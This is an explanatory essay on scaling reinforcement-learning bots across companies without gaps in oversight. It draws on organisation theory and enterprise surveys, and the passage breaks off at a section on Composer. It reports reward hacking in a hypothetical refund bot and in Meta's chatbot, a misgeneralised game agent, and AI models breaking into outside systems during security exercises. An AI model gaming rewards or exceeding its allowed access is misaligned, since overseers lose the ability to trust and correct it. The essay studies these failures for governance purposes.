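# Can reinforcement-learning bots be scaled across companies without gaps in oversight?

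## Reinforcement learning, bots and decision rights

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions, so that it learns to choose actions that earn more reward. Researchers developed much of it on board games and simulations. Companies now use it to decide which phone notifications to send, match drivers with passengers, order stock, correct restaurant menus and find bugs in code. An RL bot is a deployed program that has learned to choose its actions at least partly through RL. The term covers both a small controller that picks one of five settings and a language model that operates business software.

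Reinforcement-learning bots make decisions in a company's name, often in very large numbers, and someone in the company is responsible for them. Oversight is that person's ability to see, judge, stop and undo what a bot does. Whether it can keep up as bots spread between departments and industries depends partly on how rewards shape a bot's behaviour, which is a question for computer science. It also depends on who in a firm may make which decisions, which organisation theorists and economists have studied since the 1940s.

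A hypothetical retailer uses an RL bot to decide 20,000 refund claims a day. The bot may pay claims of up to $50 on its own. For larger claims, it can only make a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. If every claim were for $50 and the bot paid them all, the company would pay out $1 million in a day without human approval.

### How a bot learns from reward

RL treats a job as a series of steps. At each step, the bot receives a description of the situation, called the *state*. For a refund, the state is the claim, the customer's order history and perhaps a photograph of a broken mug. The bot then takes an *action* by paying, refusing, asking for more evidence or passing the claim to the supervisor. A formula or automated grader, called the *reward function*, uses the result to calculate a number, the *reward*. The retailer might use the week's profit from that customer, calculated as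 purchases minus refunds. The *policy* is the learned rule the bot uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts it so that actions leading to higher rewards become more likely.

The bot has to learn by trial because no one gives it the right answer to a claim. The trials must include actions that it currently rates as second best, since otherwise a mistaken rating would never be found. For the refund bot, this means experimentally refusing a few claims that it would normally pay.

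Rewards may arrive long after the action that earned them. Training therefore aims at the *discounted return*, a weighted sum of the present reward and all later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. The best policy has the highest average G.

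Engineers choose the discount factor γ, and their choice can determine whether a bot pays a claim. Suppose a customer asks for a $30 refund. If refused, the customer will leave for good. If paid, they will bring in $5 of profit every week, starting next week. With γ = 0.95 per week, those future profits are worth $95 today, so paying the claim has a return of +65. With γ = 0.5, they are worth only $5, so paying has a return of −25 and refusing, with a return of zero, is better. The company's refund rules are the same in both cases, so a manager who read only those rules would not see the difference.

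*Offline RL* trains a bot on stored records of past decisions and their results, while *online RL* trains it on what it does while deployed. Offline training avoids experimenting on customers, but the records cover only what earlier decision-makers did, so the bot can assign unrealistic values to actions they rarely took.

Records that cover too few situations can also mislead people who judge a bot before its release. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) built a simulated market and used stored sales data to rank six pricing strategies whose true value was known from the simulation. When the data came from randomly assigned discounts, a standard evaluation method ranked the strategies no better than chance (the correlation with the true ranking was −0.04). The best strategy was never to discount. Under that strategy, customers had little reason to expect discounts,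 and the records hardly covered that situation. Records pooled from seven different past strategies did cover it, and the correlation rose to 0.70.

Many companies prefer to combine the two methods. Engineers using Horizon, Facebook's platform for training such bots, first trained a notification policy entirely on logs from the system it was to replace. They then gave it a fraction of live traffic, kept some random experimentation, and retrained it every day on the data it produced. According to Rawat, the policy initially performed about as well as the old system and improved as its own data replaced the old system's logs.

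### What separates an RL bot from other automation

Scripted office automation follows rules that a person wrote. For example, a script might pay any claim under $20 from a customer with no other claim that year, and anyone who can read the script can find the line that caused a payment. An RL bot's policy consists of numbers set during training, and no single line explains a payment, so somebody has to probe the bot with test cases or study its records to find out why it paid.

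A predictive model may estimate an 83% chance that a claim is fraudulent, but a person sets the threshold and decides what happens to claims above it. In an RL bot, training determines both. RL is worth the added complexity only if an action now changes the situation later, and Horizon includes a tool that checks for this before anyone trains a policy. Rawat explains that a prediction model is enough if nothing in the present state helps to predict the next one. If the action changes nothing that later affects reward, engineers need only estimate the payoff of each action separately. Refunds would justify RL if the handling of one claim affected whether the customer came back or claimed again.

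AI agents are the hardest bots to classify, because a company can improve them with or without RL. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that takes several steps with software tools to reach a goal. Microsoft's *Outcome-driven learning systems* (2026), written for business customers, describes two ways to improve one. The company can leave the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and rewrite the prompts, written procedures and tool descriptions around them. In Microsoft's example, this alone raised a customer-support agent's score from 0.60 to 0.92 on the company's rubric, a scored list of what counts as work done right. Or the company can change the weights through RL, using the rubric as the reward. An agent improved only in the first way has not been trained on the company's reward, so findings about it do not automatically hold for RL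 bots.

This boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. The developer of a rented model has usually already trained it with RL, using rewards the developer chose. Software that keeps whichever prompt scores best is also optimizing a score, so a flawed rubric can do harm even if the model's weights don't change. Still, a company that trains on its own reward has had to write down a formula for good work, and whoever approved that formula can be held accountable for it.

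### Narrow controllers

The older kind of RL bot is a narrow controller that adjusts one component of a system the company already runs. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, a conventional matching program assigns drivers every two seconds, and RL supplies only estimates of long-run value for the program to weigh. At Meta, RL tunes the parameters of an existing bidding rule for advertising auctions, and only the tuned rule goes live. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a controller at the food-delivery company DoorDash that picks among five settings for the courier-assignment software.

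Nearly all the adequately documented field deployments that Rawat found share the same features. Decisions repeat in high volume and leave dense logs, mistakes are bounded and reversible, and an older system can take over. For example, BCOOLER, which controls building cooling, returns control to the ordinary controller when it finds no safe action. The gains are typically one or two per cent over a well-tuned predecessor, which is worthwhile mainly at enormous scale, and almost every confirmed deployment belongs to a handful of very large technology firms. The one operator from outside technology, a budget hotel chain, got its bot into use only after reducing the action to a single discount that its managers could interpret. Rawat's record includes only tests on historical data for finance, and nothing for healthcare. Firms have commercial reasons not to disclose such systems, so there are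 probably more deployments than Rawat found.

Much of the safety of these controllers comes from how few actions they can take. A reviewer who knows the five settings knows everything the bot can do, even without knowing when it will choose each setting.

### Language models trained on a company's reward

The newer family lacks that protection. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the earlier practice of training language models to give answers that people prefer. In that practice, each exercise is a single step in which the model receives a prompt, produces an answer and gets a score, so there are no later rewards to discount. In what the paper calls agentic RL, the language model is the policy, and it acts over many steps while seeing only part of its surroundings. Its actions include ordinary text and calls to software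 tools, which can look something up or change something outside the model. The model receives a reward when it completes the task, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress, and training maximises the discounted return just as it does for a dispatch controller.

The model attempts a task many times in a replayable copy of the working environment, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. Modal's *Scaling reinforcement learning at Applied Compute* (2026), a post by a cloud-computing supplier about its customer, describes copies detailed enough to imitate Salesforce, Slack and a client's internal systems. Applied Compute trains custom agents for other companies. Its work includes a bug-catching agent for the software firm Cognition and a menu-correction model for DoorDash.

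A reward function can be built from experts' checks of finished work, as it was for the menu model. When a restaurant joins DoorDash, an AI system turns its photographs, PDFs and text into a structured menu. The system handled most menus well but did poorly on the less common, messy ones, for which DoorDash relied on its own experts. Applied Compute's *Automating Merchant Onboarding at DoorDash* (2026) reports that these experts disagreed about how to build a menu but agreed much more readily when they only had to check a finished menu against the correct answer. The team therefore automated the checking, adjusting a grader until its results matched the experts' and stayed consistent from one run to the next. The grader sorted errors by type under DoorDash's style guidelines and converted them into a single number, which became the reward.

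The resulting model corrects the older system's draft menus. Human graders first tested it under conditions like those of live use. DoorDash then ran the old and new versions on a large sample of menus, with human reviewers grading both, and the share of low-quality menus was roughly 30% lower with the new version. DoorDash has since rolled the model out to all its US menu traffic. Applied Compute is describing its own product and gives no absolute rates, so the fall could have been from 10% to 7% or from 1% to 0.7%. The human grading makes the result more believable than a score from the grader used in training, because training had pushed the model towards whatever that grader rewarded.

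This is a fairly simple case by Zhang and colleagues' standard, since the model seems to receive one draft and return one correction. Even so, the experts' judgement now enters mainly through the grader and the tests before release, while the model corrects the individual menus. Someone at DoorDash needed the authority to make this shift.

### Proposing, approving, carrying out, checking

A decision right is the standing power to settle a question for the organisation without asking anyone first. In the best-known analysis of these rights, *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided every decision into initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (checking the results and rewarding people accordingly). They called initiation and implementation *decision management*, and ratification and monitoring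 *decision control*.

Fama and Jensen wanted to explain why large companies survive when the managers who run them mostly spend other people's money. They argued that surviving organisations give management and control of the same decision to different people. A small firm doesn't need this separation if its decision-makers are also its owners, because they bear the losses from their own mistakes. In a large firm, many people hold knowledge that is hard to pass on, so it makes sense to let them propose and act while others approve and check. Fama and Jensen note that auditors apply the same principle to bookkeeping, where whoever sends out the bills should not also receive or record the customers' payments.

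The hypothetical retailer follows this pattern for refunds above $50. The bot initiates the refund, the supervisor ratifies it, and an audit team can monitor the process. Below $50, the bot initiates, ratifies and implements the refund, leaving only monitoring to people. That monitoring can also weaken if the bot marks each claim as "resolved" or "unresolved" and managers evaluate the bot by counting those marks. The bot would then be both handling claims and recording whether they were resolved, two jobs that an auditor would keep separate.

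Fama and Jensen's theory concerns managers who pursue their own interests at the owners' expense. A refund bot's conduct can also depart from the company's interests, even though the bot has no personal interests, because the reward function may leave out something the company cares about. The bot also bears none of the losses it causes. By that reasoning, even a small shop whose owner could sensibly handle all four steps alone has grounds to separate them once a bot takes over some of them. The counterargument is that requiring a human to ratify each of 20,000 claims a day would cancel most of the reason for having the bot.

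### Formal and real authority

A person can hold a decision right without controlling the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone studies them. The superior has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed superior picks the project that suits the superior best. An uninformed superior does better to rubber-stamp an informed subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly and risk something worse. The subordinate's preference therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e, even though the subordinate has no formal authority.

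Now give the superior m subordinates. Studying proposals takes effort, and each additional bit of effort costs more than the one before. In the model the superior studies each proposal up to the point where

(1 − αe)B = g′(mE)

The left side is the benefit of a little more study. B is what the superior's favourite project would bring, and α is the fraction of B that the subordinate's favourite would bring on average. The right side is the burden of that extra study, which depends on the total effort across all m subordinates. If the subordinates' knowledge stays the same, the left side does not change as m grows, so E has to fall.

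As an illustration, assume that the burden of effort grows with the square of total effort, that the superior at first understands 80% of proposals, and that the subordinates understand 90% of theirs. The subordinates then have real authority over 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of decisions. With ten times as many proposals, the superior understands only 8%, and the subordinates' share rises to 0.92 × 0.9, or about 83%. The superior still signs every approval and may overrule any of them, but for most proposals no longer has the knowledge that would give a reason to do so.

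In the model, superiors also check less when the subordinate's aims are close to their own, so a better reward function will tend to reduce checking of bots. They check less when a decision is urgent too, because each hour of study delays the benefit.

Aghion and Tirole also argued that overload can be useful, because subordinates who expect to get their way work harder at finding good projects. In their model, a well-run firm deliberately keeps its superiors somewhat overloaded for that reason. This benefit probably would not carry over to a trained bot, which does not learn more about a claim because its supervisor is busy. The retailer would lose control without gaining the extra initiative that compensates for it among people. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which traces this line of theory back to Herbert Simon, notes that most of it predates modern AI and does not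 consider a decision-maker that is itself an adaptive model.

A bot may also shape what the approver knows. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI systems that draw up the options and frame the trade-offs for managers. It concludes that such a system can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off. Suppose the refund bot sends the supervisor a $400 claim with a two-line summary and a recommendation to pay. Unless the supervisor opens the original file, everything they know about the claim comes from the bot.

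For payments below $50, the retailer has chosen what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior may review the result and intervene later. Because reversing a decision has a cost, a rational superior reverses only the expensive mistakes. Recovering a wrongly paid $40 from a customer would probably cost more than $40 in staff time and goodwill. Most individual errors will therefore stand, and the supervisor's power will in practice be over the bot's future payments.

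### Competence, access and authority

In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) distinguish three properties of an AI agent. *Competence* is what it can work out or plan, *affordance*, or technical access, is what its tools make possible, and *authority* is what effects the surrounding system will permit on someone's behalf. They argue that greater competence does not by itself justify greater authority. Evidence that an agent performs well does not show that it will resist a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message, or that a newly added tool will stay within the old limits.

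The retailer could get any of the three wrong independently. Its bot might judge $200 claims as accurately as the supervisor but have no right to pay them. Company rules might cap the bot's payments at $50 while its payment key works for any amount up to $500, because the finance department issues only one kind of key. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that an assessment has to cover what a system can cause as well as what it is allowed to do, since written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them.

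Authority is also granted for particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, treats permission to propose, execute, approve and stop an action as separate rights that different parties can hold. The refund bot may execute a $50 payment and propose a $400 one, but the supervisor holds the right to switch it off. Under the framework, a human sign-off has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. A supervisor who has ten seconds per claim and sees only the bot's summary does not meet that standard.

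The $50 limit is meant to be the bot's authority ceiling, the outer limit of what it may do, which a person sets and the bot cannot change. The payment system therefore has to reject a $51 refund from the bot unless the supervisor has approved it. If the limit exists only in the company rules, the bot can pay whatever its key allows.

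## What an oversight gap is, and the argument that growth creates them

The $50 limit caps what the refund bot can lose on a single claim, but it doesn't show whether the bot is paying the right claims or correct its mistakes. That takes oversight, which means someone is able to see, judge, stop and undo the bot's decisions. An *oversight gap* is a class of consequential decisions for which at least one of these four abilities is missing.

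*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into only two activities, monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. It assesses oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Splitting each activity in two makes it easier to find a fault. For example, a company needs an inventory if it doesn't know it has a bot, and expertise if it can't tell good refunds from bad ones.

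Effective oversight depends on the overseer as well as the tools. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions an overseer must meet. *Causal power* means that some action available to the overseer would avert the risk, and *epistemic access* means knowing that the risk is coming and which action would help. *Self-control* means being able to carry out that action, and *fitting intentions* means wanting to. A supervisor whose bonus depends on claims closed per hour may have the technical means to halt the refund bot but not want to use them.

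### Which ability is missing

A gap in seeing exists when the bot leaves no usable record, or when nobody responsible knows it is running. For example, the retailer's marketing team might set up a second bot that sends vouchers to unhappy customers without telling the finance department.

A gap in judging occurs when the supervisor has the record but can't tell whether the decision was right. For example, the log may show a $45 payment but not the photograph that justified it, or the supervisor may not know what a forged receipt looks like.

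A gap in stopping means that the supervisor can see the bot going wrong but can't stop it promptly. Suppose fraudsters have found a wording that always gets a claim paid, only the software supplier can withdraw the bot's payment key, and the supplier's office opens in nine hours. At 20,000 claims a day, the bot will decide another 7,500 before then.

The last kind of gap occurs when a company can't undo what a bot has done. A retailer can reverse an entry in its own books, but it can't recall a customer's address that the bot has sent to a stranger. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not work well on AI agents, and that some of the agents' actions are irreversible.

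The later abilities depend on the earlier ones. Nobody can judge or stop a bot they don't know about, so if only marketing knows about a voucher bot, the finance department has none of the four abilities. It makes sense to classify a gap by the earliest missing ability, because fixing the later ones does little good until that one is in place.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the refund bot writes every decision to a complete and legible log that nobody reads. The supervisor could check any single refund, but not all of them. At 30 seconds an entry, reading one day's log would take about 167 hours, a full working day for 21 people.

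A reviewer can detect common mistakes without reading the whole log. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of 100 entries has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake, and five daily samples together have a 99% chance. The gap exists because no one has the job and the hours to sample the log. Giving someone both would close much of it, even though 99.5% of entries would stay unread. Sampling would still miss most rare, serious mistakes. If one claim a day hides a large fraud, the daily sample will miss it 199 times out of 200.

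Suppose the bot has a working stop button on a shared dashboard, but its owner left the company in March. Any of forty employees could press the button, but none of them is watching the bot or knows whether they are responsible for stopping it. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight requires an organisation to explicitly designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. By that standard, the bot has a gap in stopping. An automatic cut-out that halts the bot when an hour's payments pass $30,000 would limit the damage, but someone would still have to find out what went wrong and decide when to restart the bot.

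The hardest case is a reversible error that is discovered a month late. Suppose retraining makes the bot refuse valid claims for broken mugs. The retailer can pay those customers at any time, so every refusal is reversible in principle. But after a month, some of them have permanently stopped buying from the retailer, and the bot has decided about 600,000 more claims. The company therefore has limited time to undo an error, and how long depends on how fast the harm spreads beyond what it can reverse.

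Gaube and colleagues separate *real-time oversight*, in which people correct single outputs before they do harm, from *systemic oversight*, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Discovering the mug problem after a month is successful systemic oversight because it protects future customers, but the company could not undo the harm for customers who had already left. A company that relies on monthly reviews should count that as a gap if losing those customers matters.

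### No gap at all, or no gap that matters

A company with no oversight gaps could see, judge, stop and undo everything its bots decide, down to a $4 refund. Few companies have had that much control over their human staff. Shop assistants, for example, have always given refunds that no manager looked at. A more useful standard is that wherever a company lacks one of these four abilities, the harm stays small.

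One rough measure is the loss that builds up before anyone stops it:

loss = n × p × L × T

Here n is the number of decisions a day, p the share that are wrong, L the average unrecoverable loss from a wrong one, and T the number of days until someone notices and stops the bot. With 20,000 claims a day, 1% of them wrong and $40 lost each time, the retailer loses $8,000 if the problem lasts a day and $240,000 if it lasts a month.

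No single $40 payment is consequential, so a company that judges decisions one at a time, rather than as a class, will conclude that it has no gap. A company may also tolerate a missing ability if it can reduce another term in the formula. If the retailer can't recover wrong payments, it can still lower the authority ceiling to reduce L, or sample the log to reduce T.

The measure can miss harm to customers. If the bot refuses valid claims more often when customers have foreign names, the retailer's accounts may show a saving. The formula is also of little use for disasters so rare that nobody can estimate p.

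### The argument that growth must create gaps

The worry about growth is that n, p and T may all rise without anyone having decided that they should. Chatterjee (2026), in *The Agentic Governance Gap*, sets out much of the case for AI agents in general. Companies widen agents' permissions a little at a time without reviewing what the permissions add up to, and they connect agents to more and more internal systems. Agents then delegate work to other agents, and human oversight recedes with each step. With the addition of a point about learning from reward, the argument has four premises:

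1. A bot trained by reward acts in ways its approvers did not specify, and retraining changes it, so approval expires.
2. Its decision rights grow without fresh approval.
3. Its actions multiply faster than people's capacity to review them.
4. Some harms arise between bots, where no owner is looking.

Therefore, growth ends in consequential decisions that nobody oversees.

The first half of premise 1 is close to true by definition, since companies use RL where nobody can write down the right action for every situation. The more important question is whether the unspecified behaviour stays within a range that the approvers considered. Whoever approves DoorDash's dispatch controller approves five settings, and retraining can't add a sixth, but a language-model agent has no such list. Facebook retrains daily, so a test result there is seven versions old after a week. Premise 1 would be false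 if retrained bots reliably stayed inside the bounds their approvers had tested, or if companies repeated the approval test after each retraining and held back any version that failed.

Premise 2 is about companies' habits. Chatterjee describes engineers adding a capability for one workflow, which then quietly becomes available to every task the agent touches. The premise would be false for a company that records who approved each new permission and when, and that keeps the bot's technical limits unchanged when a second department starts using it.

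*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the plainest statement of premise 3. It argues that agents act faster and in greater volume than the person legally responsible for them can control, and that the mismatch becomes acute when a few people answer for many agents. The premise matters only if review has to grow in proportion to the number of actions, and often it doesn't. A random sample of 100 entries is as likely to contain a common mistake when the log has two million entries as when it has 20,000.

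A company could refute premise 3 by showing that, as the number of actions its bots took grew tenfold, it still found serious errors as quickly and missed no larger a share of them. Some hope to achieve this by having AI agents monitor other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that the monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that monitoring identifies problems but does not itself prevent them.

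Premise 4 is about harms that no single bot causes on its own. Suppose the refund bot learns that customers with broken mugs stay loyal if they get a free replacement. The stock-ordering bot counts each replacement as a sale and orders more mugs from the same faulty batch, while both bots' owners see good scores.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, that some failures emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. This premise is weaker inside one company, which can put someone in charge of the whole operation. It would be false if incident records showed that at least one owner's monitoring regularly caught such failures in time to act. Reid and colleagues base their analysis on language-model agents and do not claim that it extends to narrow RL systems.

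The conclusion doesn't depend on all four premises. A decision can escape oversight if changed behaviour or wider decision rights lead a bot to do something nobody approved, and overloaded reviewers then miss it. Harms between bots can also escape oversight, even if every owner approves and reviews everything their own bot does. Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to show that people can catch harms between bots, and that either review or approval keeps up with growth.

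The argument also assumes that the unseen decisions will be consequential. If authority ceilings hold for both individual decisions and their total, growth may produce many unreviewed decisions but little harm. The word "ends" is also too strong, because the premises describe tendencies, and a company can resist each of them, though doing so has drawbacks. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which draws on agent platforms in use at a company of Fortune 50 scale, accepts that agents fail in qualitatively different ways at each scale of deployment. It assigns a different kind of control to each scale, treating the problem as hard but manageable.

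### What companies report

Surveys give some idea of how often each ability is missing. Nearly all of them cover AI agents of any kind, not just reinforcement-learning bots, and most of the sponsors sell products that would help supply the missing abilities.

The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), published in September, reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, while 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

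The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a cybersecurity association, published a much higher figure. In its survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% reported discovering previously unknown AI agents in the past year. The headline was that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments, but a company that finds such an agent has begun to close the gap. The figure shows that agents often appear without registration and that companies find some of them. In the same survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

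Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for the security vendor Cequence. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed reports that 47% lacked an "automated, centralized inventory" of their agents. Infosecurity Magazine describes the same finding as the lack of a "reliable" inventory, which is a more serious failing, because a company that tracks its agents in an accurate spreadsheet has a reliable inventory even though it isn't automated.

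Judging is harder to measure in a survey. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily and completely produce a record of what a particular agent had done over the previous 30 days, and without that record a reviewer has little to judge. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports the results of a second EY survey, published in December, of 1,754 business and government leaders in 25 countries. In that survey, 62% said capable human judgement covered most or all of their agents, but only 23% applied it consistently to every agent, and 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions.

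In EY's December survey, 65% of organisations said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. EMA asked about a stricter ability, and only 32% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means. Another 55% could detect one within hours but had to contain it manually. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so many agents that are no longer needed probably still have working credentials.

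A stop button also needs someone with the authority to press it. Quinn's *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* cites an earlier EY poll of 500 US technology industry leaders, which found that only half of firms let their ethics and governance leaders halt unsafe AI projects. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

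IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) describes an IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East. It reports that 98% had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 17% named the chief information or technology officer, the most common choice, as responsible for harm by agents. Each company may still have a clear owner, with different companies giving the job to different people.

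A study for the data-recovery company Rubrik, carried by AAP, found that 30% of organisations had robust, tested ways to roll back harmful agent actions. In EY's December survey, only 6% reported having monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

In EY's September survey, 47% of decision-makers acknowledged knowing that their organisation had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). The figure includes anyone who knew of even one bypass, but leaves out bypasses that respondents didn't know about. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found a likely reason in interviews with 154 executives. Some companies still use reviews designed for six-month projects, and some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it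 (Help Net Security, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*).

The largest sample comes from the research firm Vanson Bourne, which surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports the results and quotes the chief executive of the consultancy Avanade, but doesn't say who paid for the survey. For each of five categories of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. That isn't necessarily a gap, since a bot that can only choose among five safe settings also acts without routine review. But 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision, which is stronger evidence of a gap.

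### How much weight the figures can bear

These numbers range from 29% to 99% and depend heavily on what counts as a problem. EMA found that 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, with 29% reporting measurable impact and 36% catching a near miss. In EY's September survey, 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. In EY's December survey, 99% had experienced an agent issue or near miss, including incorrect actions that were blocked before they had any effect.

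Press releases can exaggerate survey findings further. Cequence's release, which Global Security Mag printed as *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*, stated that 31% of agent pilots had been paused, discontinued or abandoned. TechInformed's account shows that EMA had asked respondents what happened to most of their pilots that did not reach production. The 31% is therefore the share of respondents who gave those answers about their unfinished pilots, and the share of all pilots could be much lower. The release also presented Cequence's product, which checks an agent's authorisation when it acts, as the remedy for the problem the survey found.

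Sampling adds more uncertainty. Even a random sample of 202 would leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way on EMA's 47%, and vendors' surveys seldom use random samples. Respondents are also reporting on their own organisations. In a survey for the software vendor AvePoint, 72% of those who were "very confident" that they could prevent unauthorised AI-related access to data had suffered such an incident in the past year, according to IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*. Vendors benefit from alarming answers and executives from reassuring ones, so the errors don't all skew the results in the same direction.

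Surveys with different sponsors, questions and respondents repeatedly find that policies and confidence are more common than working controls, and this pattern is more believable than any single percentage.

The surveys provide much less evidence about growth, because most of them cover companies at only one point in time. AvePoint's annual survey is a partial exception. The share of organisations unable to tell whether staff were using unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year, which fits the argument that growth creates gaps. EY's December survey offers some evidence against that argument. Among the 6% of companies with monitoring, detection and recovery in place, 54% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the rest. EY cautions that this is a correlation, but the result suggests that at least some companies have both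 delegated more to agents and increased their control over them.

Reinforcement learning hardly appears in these surveys. Vanson Bourne's nearest category was "predictive analytics and machine learning", and a manager asked about AI agents will probably think of a customer-service assistant rather than a controller that adjusts courier assignments. Many of the agents that respondents had in mind are RL bots in the broad sense, because developers trained the underlying models with RL. But a missing inventory or a forgotten credential causes the same trouble however the bot learned. The surveys are therefore useful mainly as evidence of how decision rights spread and whether people can keep up, and they provide almost no evidence on whether retraining invalidates an approval.

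## Why one approval does not cover a bot that keeps learning

A company that approves a bot has tested one version of it, under certain conditions, and scored the results by some measure. If the measure leaves out something the company cares about, the bot may have passed by *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. If conditions later differ from those in training, the bot faces *distribution shift*. *Retraining* replaces the version that passed with a different one. Premise 1 of the argument about growth, that approval expires, depends on how often these things happen and on whether a company can give an approval that remains valid when they do.

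### How a refund bot learns to delay

Suppose the retailer wants its refund bot to save money without annoying customers. The reward function subtracts one point for every dollar the bot pays out and 50 points for every complaint. Customers can complain only after the bot has decided their claim.

The bot loses 40 points if it pays a valid $40 claim. If it refuses, it loses 30 points on average if 60% of refused customers complain. But it can also ask for another photograph, which carries no penalty, and half the customers give up each time it asks. If it asks three times and then pays whoever is left, it pays one customer in eight and loses only 5 points on average, so training will favour asking.

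The managers who approved the bot see payouts and complaints falling, as they had hoped. They allowed it to ask for evidence, and asking for a photograph does not breach the $50 limit. The supervisor can see every request and would probably find most of them reasonable. This is a gap in judging, because nobody counts the customers who gave up.

A test before release could reveal the problem if it measured how many valid claims were paid. But if the retailer tests the bot with the formula it used for training, the version that delays most will get the best score.

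Meta saw a milder case with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a language model partly to attract "love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a second model to predict which answers would get one and made its prediction part of the reward. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on this prediction received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly.

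The prediction had looked reliable beforehand because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But nobody had trained those versions to raise that score. A measure can work well for comparing bots that weren't trained on it and still fail once a bot learns from it.

### When conditions change and the bot does not

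A bot's approval can become outdated even if the bot does not change. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known example from a video game. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits earn the same score on such levels, so testing on them cannot show which one the agent has learned. The difference appears only when the coin is somewhere else.

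The refund bot might learn to pay every claim for a broken mug because nearly all such claims in its training records were genuine. That works until customers notice and start making false claims. Here the bot itself has caused the change in claims. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, call this *exogenous feedback*, meaning that the surroundings change in response to the deployed system. They consider it unavoidable in practice, because designers cannot fit everything the system might affect into its reward function. A test on last year's claims can't include the false claims that customers will make once they learn how the bot behaves.

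Test designers can also overlook a combination of circumstances. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, investigated four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most worrying incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked a permitted solution. It considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to mount an attack. Still, a company that approves an agent after ordinary tests has little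 evidence about what the agent will do when its instructions contradict what it finds.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Retraining can outpace approval even if conditions stay the same. A bot that learns offline, like DoorDash's dispatch controller, changes only when engineers train it again. Cursor, an AI coding company, retrains Composer, its language model for writing and editing software, far more often.

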